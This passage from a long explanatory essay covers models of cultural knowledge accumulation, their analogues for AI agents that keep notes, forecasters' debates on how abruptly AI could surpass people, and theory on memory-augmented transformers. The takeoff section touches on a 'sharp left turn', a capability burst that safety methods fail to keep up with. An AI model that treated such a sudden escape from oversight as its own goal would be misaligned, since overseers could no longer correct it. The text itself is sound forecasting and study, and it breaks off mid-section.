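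Another kind of threshold appears when existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge. Suppose each lesson in the workshop leads to new ones at a rate of *a* per week, so that d*n*/d*t* = *g* + *an* − *Ln*. If *L* is greater than *a*, there is still a ceiling, now at *g*/(*L* − *a*). If *L* is smaller, there is no ceiling, and the stock grows exponentially. Crossing this threshold completely changes the long-run outcome but has a much smaller effect in the first week. With *a* = 0.1, the workshop has a ceiling of 25 lessons before it starts taking notes and no ceiling afterwards, but it has only 37 lessons after one week of note-taking, compared with 412 after twenty.

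The type of creativity can also affect whether the number of traits keeps growing. When Lewis and Laland let larger stocks of traits generate more creative events, with a loss rate of 0.4, the number of traits levelled off if half of the events were inventions from scratch but grew exponentially if most were modifications and combinations.

Later simulations differ on how sharp the threshold is. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), which simulates brains and learning evolving together, social learning and large brains evolve under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeds 85%, provided most individuals already learn from others. If most start out learning alone, the required fidelity is close to 100%. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) finds a smooth relationship between how much individuals can communicate and how well the population does over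 generations, though a fraction of a bit can still determine whether performance grows or plateaus. In *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026), there can be a threshold in the number of people who copy. Below it, the shared pool of knowledge is too degraded to make copying worthwhile, and everyone goes back to learning alone.

### Tasmania and the number of learners

A population can also lose knowledge because it is too small. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait in Australia had almost all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago,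 one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago.

In Henrich's account, everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount α. Attempts vary, though, by an amount that depends on β, and occasionally a lucky mistake or experiment turns out better than the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by

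−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners in contact with one another. A larger group is more likely to include someone who surpasses the original, and the next generation copies that person. Skill improves if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577), so the harder a skill is to copy, the more people it needs.

The critical number is about 620 learners for a skill whose α is seven times β, and about 1,670 for one whose α is eight times β. Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania is 800 learners, enough to keep improving the first skill but too few to maintain the second. This is how the islanders could refine their stone tools while their bone tools got worse. Even if the population shrinks suddenly, the accumulated skill declines over many generations. With α = 8 and β = 1, a fall from 4,000 learners to 800 turns a gain of 0.87 units per generation into a loss of 0.74.

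Critics have questioned both the mathematics and the evidence. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, by Krist Vaesen, considers the objection that the result may depend on two strong assumptions, an unusual distribution of skill and learners who can identify the best person to copy. Vaesen and several colleagues renewed the criticism in 2016, using simulations in which people learned only from their parents, from random people or from the majority. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the original paper had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best person only a proportion p of the time, the whole expression is multiplied by p, so change is slower, but the critical number of learners stays the same unless p is zero.

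That answers the objection about parents fairly well, but the field evidence is less clear. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex tools. Yet *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a later assessment by Collard and others that more than two-thirds of all tests did not support the population hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted toolkits better than population size did. Henrich and colleagues object that many of these tests used census figures, when the theory concerns the number of people who share information, including those in neighbouring groups. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because nobody recorded who learned from whom.

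Laboratory results are mixed as well. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports experiments in which knowledge accumulated more readily with teaching or language, and in larger or partially connected groups. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, however, people made paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw planes by more people had better ones available to copy, but planes improved over the generations only in chains where each person saw a single earlier maker's planes. An exploratory analysis suggested that the extra examples had overloaded people's working memory.

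Even if Henrich's model is right, adding learners has a weak effect, because the change in average skill per generation depends on the logarithm of their number. Going from 800 learners to 8,000 adds only about 2.3β to that change, where β measures how much learners' results vary when they imitate the same model.

### When forgetting helps

*Is the cultural evolution of technology cumulative or combinatorial?* (Winters, 2020) reports conditions in which less forgetting is worse, unlike in the models described so far. The paper simulates 100 people whose problems and solutions are both strings of the letters A and B. A solution is better the fewer edits it takes to turn it into the problem. For the problem ABAA, ABAB is a good solution because it is one edit away, while BBBA is a poorer one because it is two edits away. Each person remembers up to four solutions, and can improve one by editing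 a single letter or by joining stored solutions together. After ten steps, people look for a longer problem. A new generation then inherits their solutions, though some newcomers may start with an empty memory.

| Newcomers who inherit nothing | Single edits only | Combination only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow growth, with diminishing returns | No growth | Much the same as single edits only |
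| Half | Little growth | Growth in bursts | Fastest growth, in bursts |
| All | No growth | Growth up to a ceiling | Growth up to a ceiling |

When people inherit solutions perfectly, they keep those that are good enough and never explore far from them. If some memories are erased, people explore further and can quickly reach distant solutions by combining existing ones. If nobody inherits anything, each generation has to start again and makes only limited progress.

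This result suggests that memory is not always beneficial, but the evidence is limited. Winters tried only three levels of loss, and the published curves show single runs. Forgetting was also indiscriminate, since a newcomer received either all of the parent's solutions or none. A population that could discard only its bad solutions might get the benefits of forgetting without the drawbacks.

### What corresponds to what in AI agents

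The quantities in these simulations have rough counterparts in a group of AI agents.

| In a human population | In a group of AI agents |
|---|---|
| People forget a skill or die without teaching it | The scaffold deletes old text, or a new session starts with an empty context window |
| Writing lowers the loss rate | External memory keeps notes after the text has gone |
| The number of people who learn from one another | The number of agents that share a store of notes |
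| Variation between attempts to copy a skill | Variation between agents' attempts at a task |
| A change of environment makes tools useless | A software update makes notes wrong |

The models fit AI agents least well on copying. Henrich's learners usually end up less skilled than the person they copy, but a computer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a file. People who share code can also copy it exactly. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied 14 years of contests in which entrants could build on one another's programs. Copying preserved earlier gains, but entrants still had to find each new improvement. Performance rose mostly through small changes to the current best entry, with sixteen successful tweaks for every successful leap.

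Agents can copy a note perfectly and then fail to find it or apply it. If an agent can make good use of 90% of its notes when it has 20, but only 30% when it has 200, a tenfold increase in notes raises the number of usable ones only from 18 to 60. The paper-plane makers may have had the same trouble with four examples. Notes probably help more if they explain why something worked. In the simulations of *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025), populations that understood what their items meant built larger repertoires than those that didn't, even when both could inherit the items.

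Perfect storage doesn't bring the loss rate down to zero either, because notes go out of date. If the workshop's original loss rate of 0.5 consisted of 0.45 from forgetting and 0.05 from lessons becoming obsolete, a notebook that never lost a page would still leave L at 0.05. In simulations by Kolodny and colleagues (2015), populations in a stable environment accumulated specialised tools and lost most of them when the environment changed, whereas frequent changes favoured tools that worked everywhere. An agent that has spent months taking notes on one version of a program risks a similar loss when the program changes.

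The number of agents is also a poor substitute for the number of people. In Henrich's formula, the benefit of a larger N is multiplied by β, the variation between attempts. Many copies of one language model are likely to make similar attempts and similar mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore less than a thousand people would. The benefit shrinks further if the copies keep separate notes. In the 2015 simulations, when ten people in a population of 100 knew everything and the other 90 knew only half, the population had about as many tools as an undivided population of fewer than 75.

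*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) applies Henrich's argument to language models trained on the output of other language models. Rare knowledge can disappear by chance over successive models, as it does from a small population, and fresh data can restore it, as migrants would. This loss affects the models' weights, not an agent's notes.

The time step in these simulations can stand for any period. In the workshop it was a week, and the number of lessons rose from 20 to 134 in twenty weeks. Agents that learned ten useful lessons an hour, and forgot at the workshop's weekly rates every hour, would make the same gain in twenty hours. Anyone who tested them every few months would see a jump, although the curve has the same shape. The simulations can't show how fast agents actually accumulate lessons worth keeping, but experiments in which agents leave notes for their successors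 can begin to measure it.

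## How forecasters argue from human history to AI agents

Long before anyone ran such experiments, forecasters argued about sudden progress in AI by comparing it with the rise of human beings. They were mostly thinking of new models, not notes and files. But the comparison is also relevant to external memory, because people owe much of their power to knowledge that outlives its discoverers. Forecasters disagree about whether AI could gain as much in the same way.

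### A small step in brains and a large one in power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, expects AI to overtake people very abruptly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of Yudkowsky's debate with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives the argument roughly as follows:

1. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and can do only a little more.
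2. Humans have about four times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and ended up with mathematics, nuclear bombs and spaceships.
3. So a modest change in a mind can release an enormous gain in ability, and earlier changes of the same size give no warning of it.
4. AI developers keep enlarging their models, and one of those steps may have the same effect.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists this argument under the name "hominid variation".

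How sudden the human advance looks depends on the timescale. Our last common ancestor with chimpanzees lived about seven million years ago. That is 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and the same share of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about a year. The comparison is forced, as the account of the debate says. On the same scale, the five thousand years since the invention of writing are about six hours. Any cultural change looks instantaneous on an evolutionary timescale, but scribes wrote for some 1,300 years before they had place-value numbers.

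Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses chess to question the idea that AI can quickly close a gap in ability between two similar brains. A novice and a world champion have much the same brain, yet computers could beat a novice in the 1950s and did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power. This evidence comes from only one game.

### Christiano's reply and Ngo's doubts

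Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument in 2018. Natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes might have made them much better at all three. It also works on individuals, who gain little by passing knowledge on to the next generation, and it doesn't favor traits that would help only their distant descendants. But AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so usefulness should grow fairly smoothly. The account of the debate compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but a company that cared about profit would have hired them years earlier.

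AI Impacts gives much the same reply. It adds that if someone had selected for human-like success, there would probably have been creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable. It also doubts that people owe their success mainly to individual intelligence, because language lets groups share what they know.

Yudkowsky accepts that selecting for general ability should change the curve, but doesn't think this means the curve will be smooth. Brains that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants, with "some added cognitive tech that didn't require new brainware". Writing and notation are the obvious examples. For agents, this suggests that notes and files could bring a very fast gain, but only to a model that is already general enough to use them.

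Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and found it plausible but "far from fully convincing". Ngo split the reply into two claims, giving a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If the reply needs both claims and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of succeeding as it stands. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress, because the estimates were rough and the argument covers only a few of the things that matter.

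The first claim depends on why other animals have so little culture. Ngo considered three explanations and estimated how likely each was to be the most important.

| Why chimpanzees lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't useful until other mental and social skills are good enough | 40% | Its value may rise abruptly |
| It would be useful, but evolution didn't select for it directly | 45% | Christiano's reply holds |
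| It is too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | It may come quickly once they are in place |

For the first explanation, Ngo cites Lewis and Laland's work on copying fidelity. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong; at 95%, it passes through about twenty. A small gain in some other ability could therefore make culture much more valuable. For the second explanation, Ngo points out that language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and that listeners may be deceived or give nothing in return. Yet many animals have evolved to help their relatives despite similar problems.

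Ngo gives the second claim 30% because whole fields can overlook something for a long time. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

Christiano's argument does not require this much. Developers can miss a good idea for years and still differ from evolution in the way that matters to his argument, because they keep a partial improvement in usefulness when they find one. Developers are also unlikely to overlook memory, because every developer has used a notebook and can see the human example that Ngo says we would have lacked.

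Another of Ngo's worries seems more serious for agents. Developers shape a model's skills indirectly, by training it on tasks they can score, and these may not be the tasks that matter most. If every training task fits inside one context window, a model that writes clear notes for a later session scores no better than one that writes useless notes, just as a chimpanzee gained little by teaching. Note-taking might improve very quickly once developers train models on jobs that run over many sessions. The effect on useful work could still be gradual, Ngo suggests, because people fill in for whatever an AI cannot do. For example, a user who explains the project again each morning already supplies some of the missing memory.

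If agents move past human level at many kinds of work in small steps, with weaker but useful versions at every stage, that will count against Yudkowsky's argument. Christiano's reply would be hard to defend if an easy change that developers could have made years earlier suddenly made the best agents far more useful.

### A step from zero that happens once

Vinding draws nearly the opposite lesson from human history. Humans surpassed chimpanzees by acquiring two things that chimpanzees lack, symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology. Each was a change from zero to one, which can happen only once. AI starts in a world that already has both, so it can extend them but not repeat the leap. Vinding explicitly applies this argument to external memory, saying that going from none to the present store of human knowledge was a qualitative leap, while still larger memories are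 "merely quantitative differences".

A change from zero can be gradual. Vinding thinks that both leaps took place mostly between early and modern humans, over thousands of years of culture, which fits the history of writing. Vinding also thinks that early humans could presumably have learned physics if someone had been there to teach them.

The argument is weaker for a single agent than for the whole world. Humanity has had libraries for a long time, but an agent that starts each session with an empty context window has no memory of its own work, so its first notes file is a step from zero. The first item of any new kind is infinitely many years ahead of its trend, as when the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one. Such jumps are common and mostly uninteresting, so AI Impacts uses a further test: if the new thing matters, it should also produce a jump in some broader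 measure that was already above zero. For an agent's memory, the number of lessons carried over to the next session starts at zero, as the number of scooters did, while the time horizon and the amount of paid work that agents complete are broader measures.

A comment on *How Smart Are Humans?* turns the argument around. If people surpassed other animals mainly by passing on knowledge, AI should have a much larger advantage, because it can pass on knowledge far better. Vinding would call this an improvement in degree, but differences in degree can have drastic effects when a process feeds on itself, as the formal models of accumulation showed for differences in loss rates. Yudkowsky makes the same point about self-improving AI by comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average and keeps growing if the average is 1.001.

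As in the workshop, growth can still be slow when the growth factor is above 1. A quantity that is multiplied by 1.001 each cycle takes about 693 cycles to double. Neutrons complete that many cycles in a tiny fraction of a second, but agents that needed an hour for each round of learning and sharing would take about a month.

Vinding's argument would look wrong if agents that shared notes soon became far more capable than people and other agents with access to the same libraries. The comment would be too optimistic about passing on knowledge if shared notes brought only modest gains even when agents copied and found them reliably.

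### Learning that each generation loses

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, offers a more specific account of the human jump in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (a "sharp left turn" is a sudden burst of ability that safety methods fail to keep up with). The reasoning goes:

1. Animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes, but almost all of it dies with them, and only changes in their genes carry over.
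2. Culture let humans keep part of what each generation had learned, which released a huge reserve of learning that had been going to waste.
3. AI developers are not wasting anything on that scale.
4. So the human jump is no reason to expect one in AI.

Pope estimates the reserve by assuming that a brain makes two updates per second. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one. Even if only 1/10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

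The proportions are different in AI training. Developers spend most of their computing power on one large training run, not on millions of small models that they delete. They train each new model from scratch, but the loss is modest because each uses much more computing power than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the new one, so even perfect reuse of their training would add little.

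Agents also lose learning in another way. The agent with the March sales report worked out why the program crashed, then lost the explanation when its context window filled up. Millions of sessions may end like this every day, which seems similar to what happens with Pope's animals. Would keeping those lessons release a comparable reserve?

As an invented but plausible example, suppose a model was trained on 20 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and now runs ten million sessions a day, reading 100,000 tokens in each. The sessions add up to a trillion tokens a day, so they match the training data in 20 days. After a year they total about 18 times the training data, which is far less than a billion times. If memory keeps one part in 10,000, as Pope assumes for culture, the year leaves 36.5 billion tokens of lessons, or less than 0.2% of the training data. Many of these lessons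 will also be duplicates, because thousands of agents run into the same bug.

However, training taught the model nothing about this company's report program, so everything the agent knows about it comes from sessions. Persistent memory could therefore transform an agent's work in one job while hardly affecting its ability in others. This would also take time, because a new memory gains lessons only as the agent works. A company that has kept records of past sessions could instead extract years of lessons at once, like the workshop that acquires its neighbour's archive.

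Step 1 is also open to doubt, because animals do pass on some of what they learn. The young of many species watch and imitate their parents. If our ancestors could already learn this way, the human jump may have come from something else, such as a language that could convey much more than imitation. Pope's conclusion depends on knowing the mechanism of the human jump and knowing that AI lacks it. If the mechanism is in doubt, we can't rule out a jump in AI on these grounds, though the doubt doesn't make one likely.

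Pope accepts that progress could also be fast by two other routes. AIs may start to contribute to AI research, or they may deliberately seek out new training data, for example by rapidly and repeatedly running and analysing biological experiments. Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the human case. An agent that tests ideas and records the results comes close to the second route, whether the results go into its notes or into a later model's training data.

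The strongest evidence against Pope's view would be an old model that matched much newer models on many unrelated kinds of work as soon as it received the stored lessons from its past sessions. Gains limited to the workplace where the lessons came from would be consistent with Pope's view.

### Ability waiting for a better scaffold

The overhang argument holds that a better scaffold could quickly release ability a model already has, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with chimpanzees. Many people found it persuasive in the spring of 2023, when developers released AutoGPT and BabyAGI. These open-source programs ran OpenAI's models in a loop, let them set their own subtasks, and gave them a searchable store of memories. Some enthusiasts expected that little more would be needed to reach AGI. But the agents often repeated the same steps or wandered off the task. Claude Code came out about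 two years later, when the models themselves were much better.

A similar loop may have failed in 2023 and succeeded later because small gains in reliability compound over many steps. In a 50-step job where any uncorrected mistake is fatal, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job 8% of the time. With the same scaffold, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 61% of the time. On this reading, models in 2023 still lacked much of the ability that enthusiasts hoped to release.

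This doesn't rule out a later overhang. Ngo asks whether new ideas and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are complements, an idea is worth more when there is more computing power, so one that researchers find late causes a bigger jump than it would have earlier. The same may hold for scaffolds and models. But the idea of letting a model keep notes and run in a loop came early, and anyone can try it again with each new model, so its value should grow as models improve. A scaffold idea that nobody has had yet is a better candidate for a jump.

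Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument also applies here. He argues that if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, companies will already have made it. He attributes past surprises such as AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, to how few people were then working to fill the gaps, and he expects fewer surprises as investment grows. AI Impacts adds that fast copying can't create a jump by itself. A new audio player can be on millions of computers within days, but it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

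If many developers keep finding small improvements, agents' capability grows faster but does not jump. But competition spreads gains out this way only when developers can see their progress. They may all use benchmarks made of short tasks and miss a memory system that helps only after an agent has worked for weeks. One company could also make a series of small improvements in private and release them together, which would look like a jump to outsiders but not to its engineers.

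The clearest evidence for an overhang would be a new scaffold that lets a year-old model match the best current agents on the tasks people pay for. If developers keep trying new scaffolds on old models and each one adds only the equivalent of a few weeks of progress, the models don't have much unused ability.

### Forecasts that turn on memory

Some recent forecasts treat memory, or continual learning (the ability to keep learning from work after training ends), as a turning point. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Henrich about human success early that year, argued that models fall short of human workers largely because they can't learn on the job. Patel expected the models' value to jump sharply once developers solved this, because copies in different jobs could pool what they had learned. By December Patel expected more gradual progress, with early, limited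 versions of continual learning improving over several years.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes a memory breakthrough in a scenario of faster progress. In early 2027, a fictional company's automated researchers, which are already speeding up its work, discover how to let a model carry its thoughts forward as internal numbers instead of text. The scenario compares a model without this ability to someone with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing everything down. The breakthrough changes the model rather than the scaffold, and makes the model less dependent on written notes. Such memory would turn out not to be necessary for rapid progress if that progress happened without it, and not to be sufficient if companies adopted it and progress stayed ordinary.

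AI progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, they all now expect that in 2027 AI will become so good at research that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AIs. Before the November update, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave only a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029.

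The speed of research persuaded them, whatever its cause. In their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had likewise looked for alternatives to the time horizon. They favoured coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and also considered revenue. A breakthrough in memory would raise all of these measures, but so would better training or more computing power. Measuring how much of a gain comes from memory requires adding or removing it while keeping the model the same.

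## What external storage adds in theory to a processor with a small window

Computer scientists can compare kinds of storage in theory by treating the model as a fixed rule that turns a limited stretch of text into the next piece of text. They then work out which problems the model can solve with each kind of storage, and what resources it needs.

### A frozen model that can run any program

Only finitely many texts fit into a context window, so a model without storage has only finitely many possible states. Computer scientists call such a device a finite automaton, and it cannot do some simple tasks, such as checking whether two strings of any length are identical. Unlimited external storage removes this limit. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a machine with a small table of rules and an endless tape, on which it reads and rewrites one symbol at a time. Some of these machines, called universal,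 can run any program given enough time and tape.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, built a universal Turing machine from Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, and an external store of named entries. The machine has 15 states and two symbols. In each cycle, the scaffold fetches the current instruction from the store, inserts the symbol at the current tape position, and sends both to the model with some worked examples. The model replies with a symbol to write, a direction to move and the name of the next instruction, and the scaffold saves all three. The tape can grow without limit, but the model receives only 29 different prompts, and Schuurmans checked that it answered each one correctly. The model's weights were frozen, and the scaffold did only simple text matching, so the scaffold could not do the computing itself.

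In theory, the store turns a finite automaton into a universal computer, but in practice it does much less. Each cycle rewrites a single symbol and requires a full call to a 540-billion-parameter model. Several other models failed the test, and even this one could not reliably follow if-then-else instructions, so Schuurmans rewrote the program with simpler conditions. A few months later, AutoGPT also combined a language model with a searchable store, and it got stuck in loops.

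Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, point out that any agent whose scaffold can run Python is universal, whatever model it contains. Universality therefore can't distinguish a good model from a useless one. They get more informative results by allowing the scaffold only simple operations:

| What the scaffold does with text that doesn't fit | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Replaces it with a summary | A fixed amount of memory, however long the input |
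| Keeps it in a queue, where the model reads from the front and adds to the back | Memory in proportion to the input |
| Lets the model read and write an external store | Universal |

The first row follows from counting. A summary of limited length can take only finitely many values, so some different long files must have the same summary. Once the original file has left the window, the system cannot tell which of those files it read. In practice, an agent has trouble because it must write the summary before it knows which details will matter. It never runs out of possible summaries, since their number is astronomically large.

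The store can also be the model's own output instead of a separate file. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a model can simulate a universal machine without any other memory if it can keep writing, because the output serves as the machine's tape.

### Steps written on the way to an answer

Written steps also help with problems that fit easily into the window. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that send text through a fixed number of layers before producing the next token. A longer problem gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, lists a thousand swaps and asks where the ball is. If some widely believed conjectures hold, a transformer that has to answer immediately can't solve this for lists of every length. If it writes down the ball's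 position after each swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written steps changes what a transformer can solve:

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more, at most |
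| About n | Everything a finite automaton can do, including the cups |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Some of these results assume small changes to the standard design, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that the setup in the last row would probably take too much compute to run on a large model. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey written after three more years of work, reports broadly the same results.

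These results are about the best possible weights, which training may never find. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested seven theories of what a transformer can do without written steps against the behaviour of trained models. Predictions that a task was hard were much more accurate than predictions that it was easy, because predictions of easiness often rest on a hand-designed network.

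Written steps have a similar problem. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked what a model can learn from short worked examples and then extend to longer problems. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking position, a model can be expected to do this only for problems in the class that the first row of the table describes. They restored the extra power with a notation that gives each cell of the tape its own label and records only changes to the cell's contents, so the model no longer has to count back through the text to find the latest value.

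Experiments support the basic prediction. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps improved results only on the kinds of problem that in theory need them.

### The Library Theorem

An agent with an external store still has to find things in it. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) examines how much work this takes. It treats the context window as a page and the store as N pages of the same size, which the model can read one at a time.

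If the N pages are in no particular order, the model can't tell what is on a page without reading it. Whatever order it reads them in, the item may be on the last one, so the worst case takes N reads. If the item is equally likely to be on any page, the average is (N + 1)/2 reads.

A tree-shaped index reduces the number of reads needed to find a page. Each index page holds b entries, and each entry covers a range of names and points to the page to read next for that range. Each index read divides the number of possible pages by b, so log_b N index reads, rounded up, narrow N pages to one, which the model then reads. With 100 entries per index page and a million stored pages, the model needs three index reads and one page read, compared with an average of about 500,000 reads without the index.

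The costs add up when an agent keeps storing its own results. Suppose the store begins with N₀ pages and gains one page at each of T steps, and the agent looks something up each time. Scanning takes on the order of T × N₀ + T²/2 reads in total, and the index takes on the order of T × log_b(N₀ + T). For a store that starts empty, with 100 entries to an index page, the worst cases are:

| Steps | Total reads by scanning | Total reads with an index |
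|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,050 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 2,899 |
| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | 29,899 |

This assumes that a good index already exists and takes little work to update. An agent has to choose what to call each note and where to put it, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it makes those choices.

### Finding one item among five hundred

Mainen tested the theorem with GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now old OpenAI model. It had to find the four-letter string that belonged to a given number, in a store with ten such pairs on each page. The strings were random, so the model could not have learned them in training. In one condition the pages were in random order, and in another they were in order of number but had no index. A third had an index that listed the range of numbers on each page, and the last had an index whose entries pointed to the wrong pages. The median numbers of pages read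 were:

| Items | Random order | Sorted, no index | Index | Corrupted index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 200 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 11 |
| 500 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 15.5 |

The results with the corrupted index show that the model was using the entries. With 500 items, it answered correctly 58% of the time with the corrupted index and 94% with no index, which suggests that notes pointing to the wrong place can be worse than no notes.

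Accuracy at 500 items was 94% with or without a correct index. The exponential gap in the theorem is in the work needed to find information, and an agent that finds the right page may still reason badly about it. The gap is also small when the store is small. The agent with the March sales report had a one-line log, which needs no index.

The page counts leave out the index, which gets longer as the store grows. Even counting every token the model processed, a search of 2,000 items took about 6,000 tokens with an index and 914,000 without one. Under a token limit, this difference can also produce a threshold. The median search without an index took 25,000 tokens at 500 items and 174,000 at 1,000, so an agent limited to 100,000 tokens would usually succeed with the smaller store and fail with the larger one.

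When Mainen repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, it needed five reads to search 500 sorted items without an index, and it was always right. It repeatedly opened the middle page and discarded the wrong half, a method GPT-4o-mini could not sustain. With the index it still needed only one read, and Mainen describes this gap too as exponential, which seems too strong. Halving takes about log₂ N reads and a tree takes about log_b N, where b is the number of entries per page. With 100 entries per page, halving therefore takes roughly 6.6 times as many reads as the tree at any size. A strong model gets most of the benefit from keeping its files sorted.

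A different failure appeared when Mainen filled the store with familiar encyclopedia facts and split the index into two levels, a list of sections and a list of pages within each. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 90% at 100 items to 27% at 200. In most trials at 200 items, it never opened a page of facts and used up its 100,000 tokens generating answers from its training. With a one-level index, accuracy stayed between 90% and 100%, so familiarity alone was not enough to cause the drop. Mainen recommends letting a language model build the index and an ordinary program follow it. This may matter less for newer models, but the GPT-5.4 runs didn't test that because they used only random strings.

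### Small errors and long tasks

The cost of a search rises smoothly with the size of the store, but smooth improvement can still look like a jump when one success depends on many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake is fatal, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The chance of success is even at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy can matter a great deal.

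| Success per step | Steps at even odds | Success on a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | Almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 13% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 82% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 98% |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small, late improvement on a test of single steps, but it can make an agent useful for a 200-step task. If errors are independent and any error causes failure, the chance of completing that task rises from about 13% to 82%.

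When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent has even odds of completing without error is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. If the time a human needs for a task is proportional to the number of steps, a scaffold that halves the error rate also doubles the time horizon, which is equivalent to 2.9 months of progress at 89 days per doubling. Cutting the error rate to a tenth is equivalent to 9.7 months.

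### Are sudden abilities an artefact of the score?

A similar calculation supports an older argument about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed "emergent" abilities, which were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, replied that the abruptness often came from the scoring. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit sum rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the digits are independent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When the three researchers scored arithmetic by the number of wrong digits instead, the sharp rise became gradual.

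Wei replied that in arithmetic only the exact answer is useful. This is also true for agents, since a company that wants its March total fixed gains little from a repair that is 90% right. But his reply doesn't address the point about prediction, because someone tracking accuracy on single digits would have seen the improvement coming. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues gave a stronger reply in 2024. They found that on some tasks, even with smoother scoring, models stayed at chance until their overall error in predicting text fell below a certain level. All-or-nothing scores can therefore make progress look like a jump, but they don't explain every jump.

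### Errors that come in clumps

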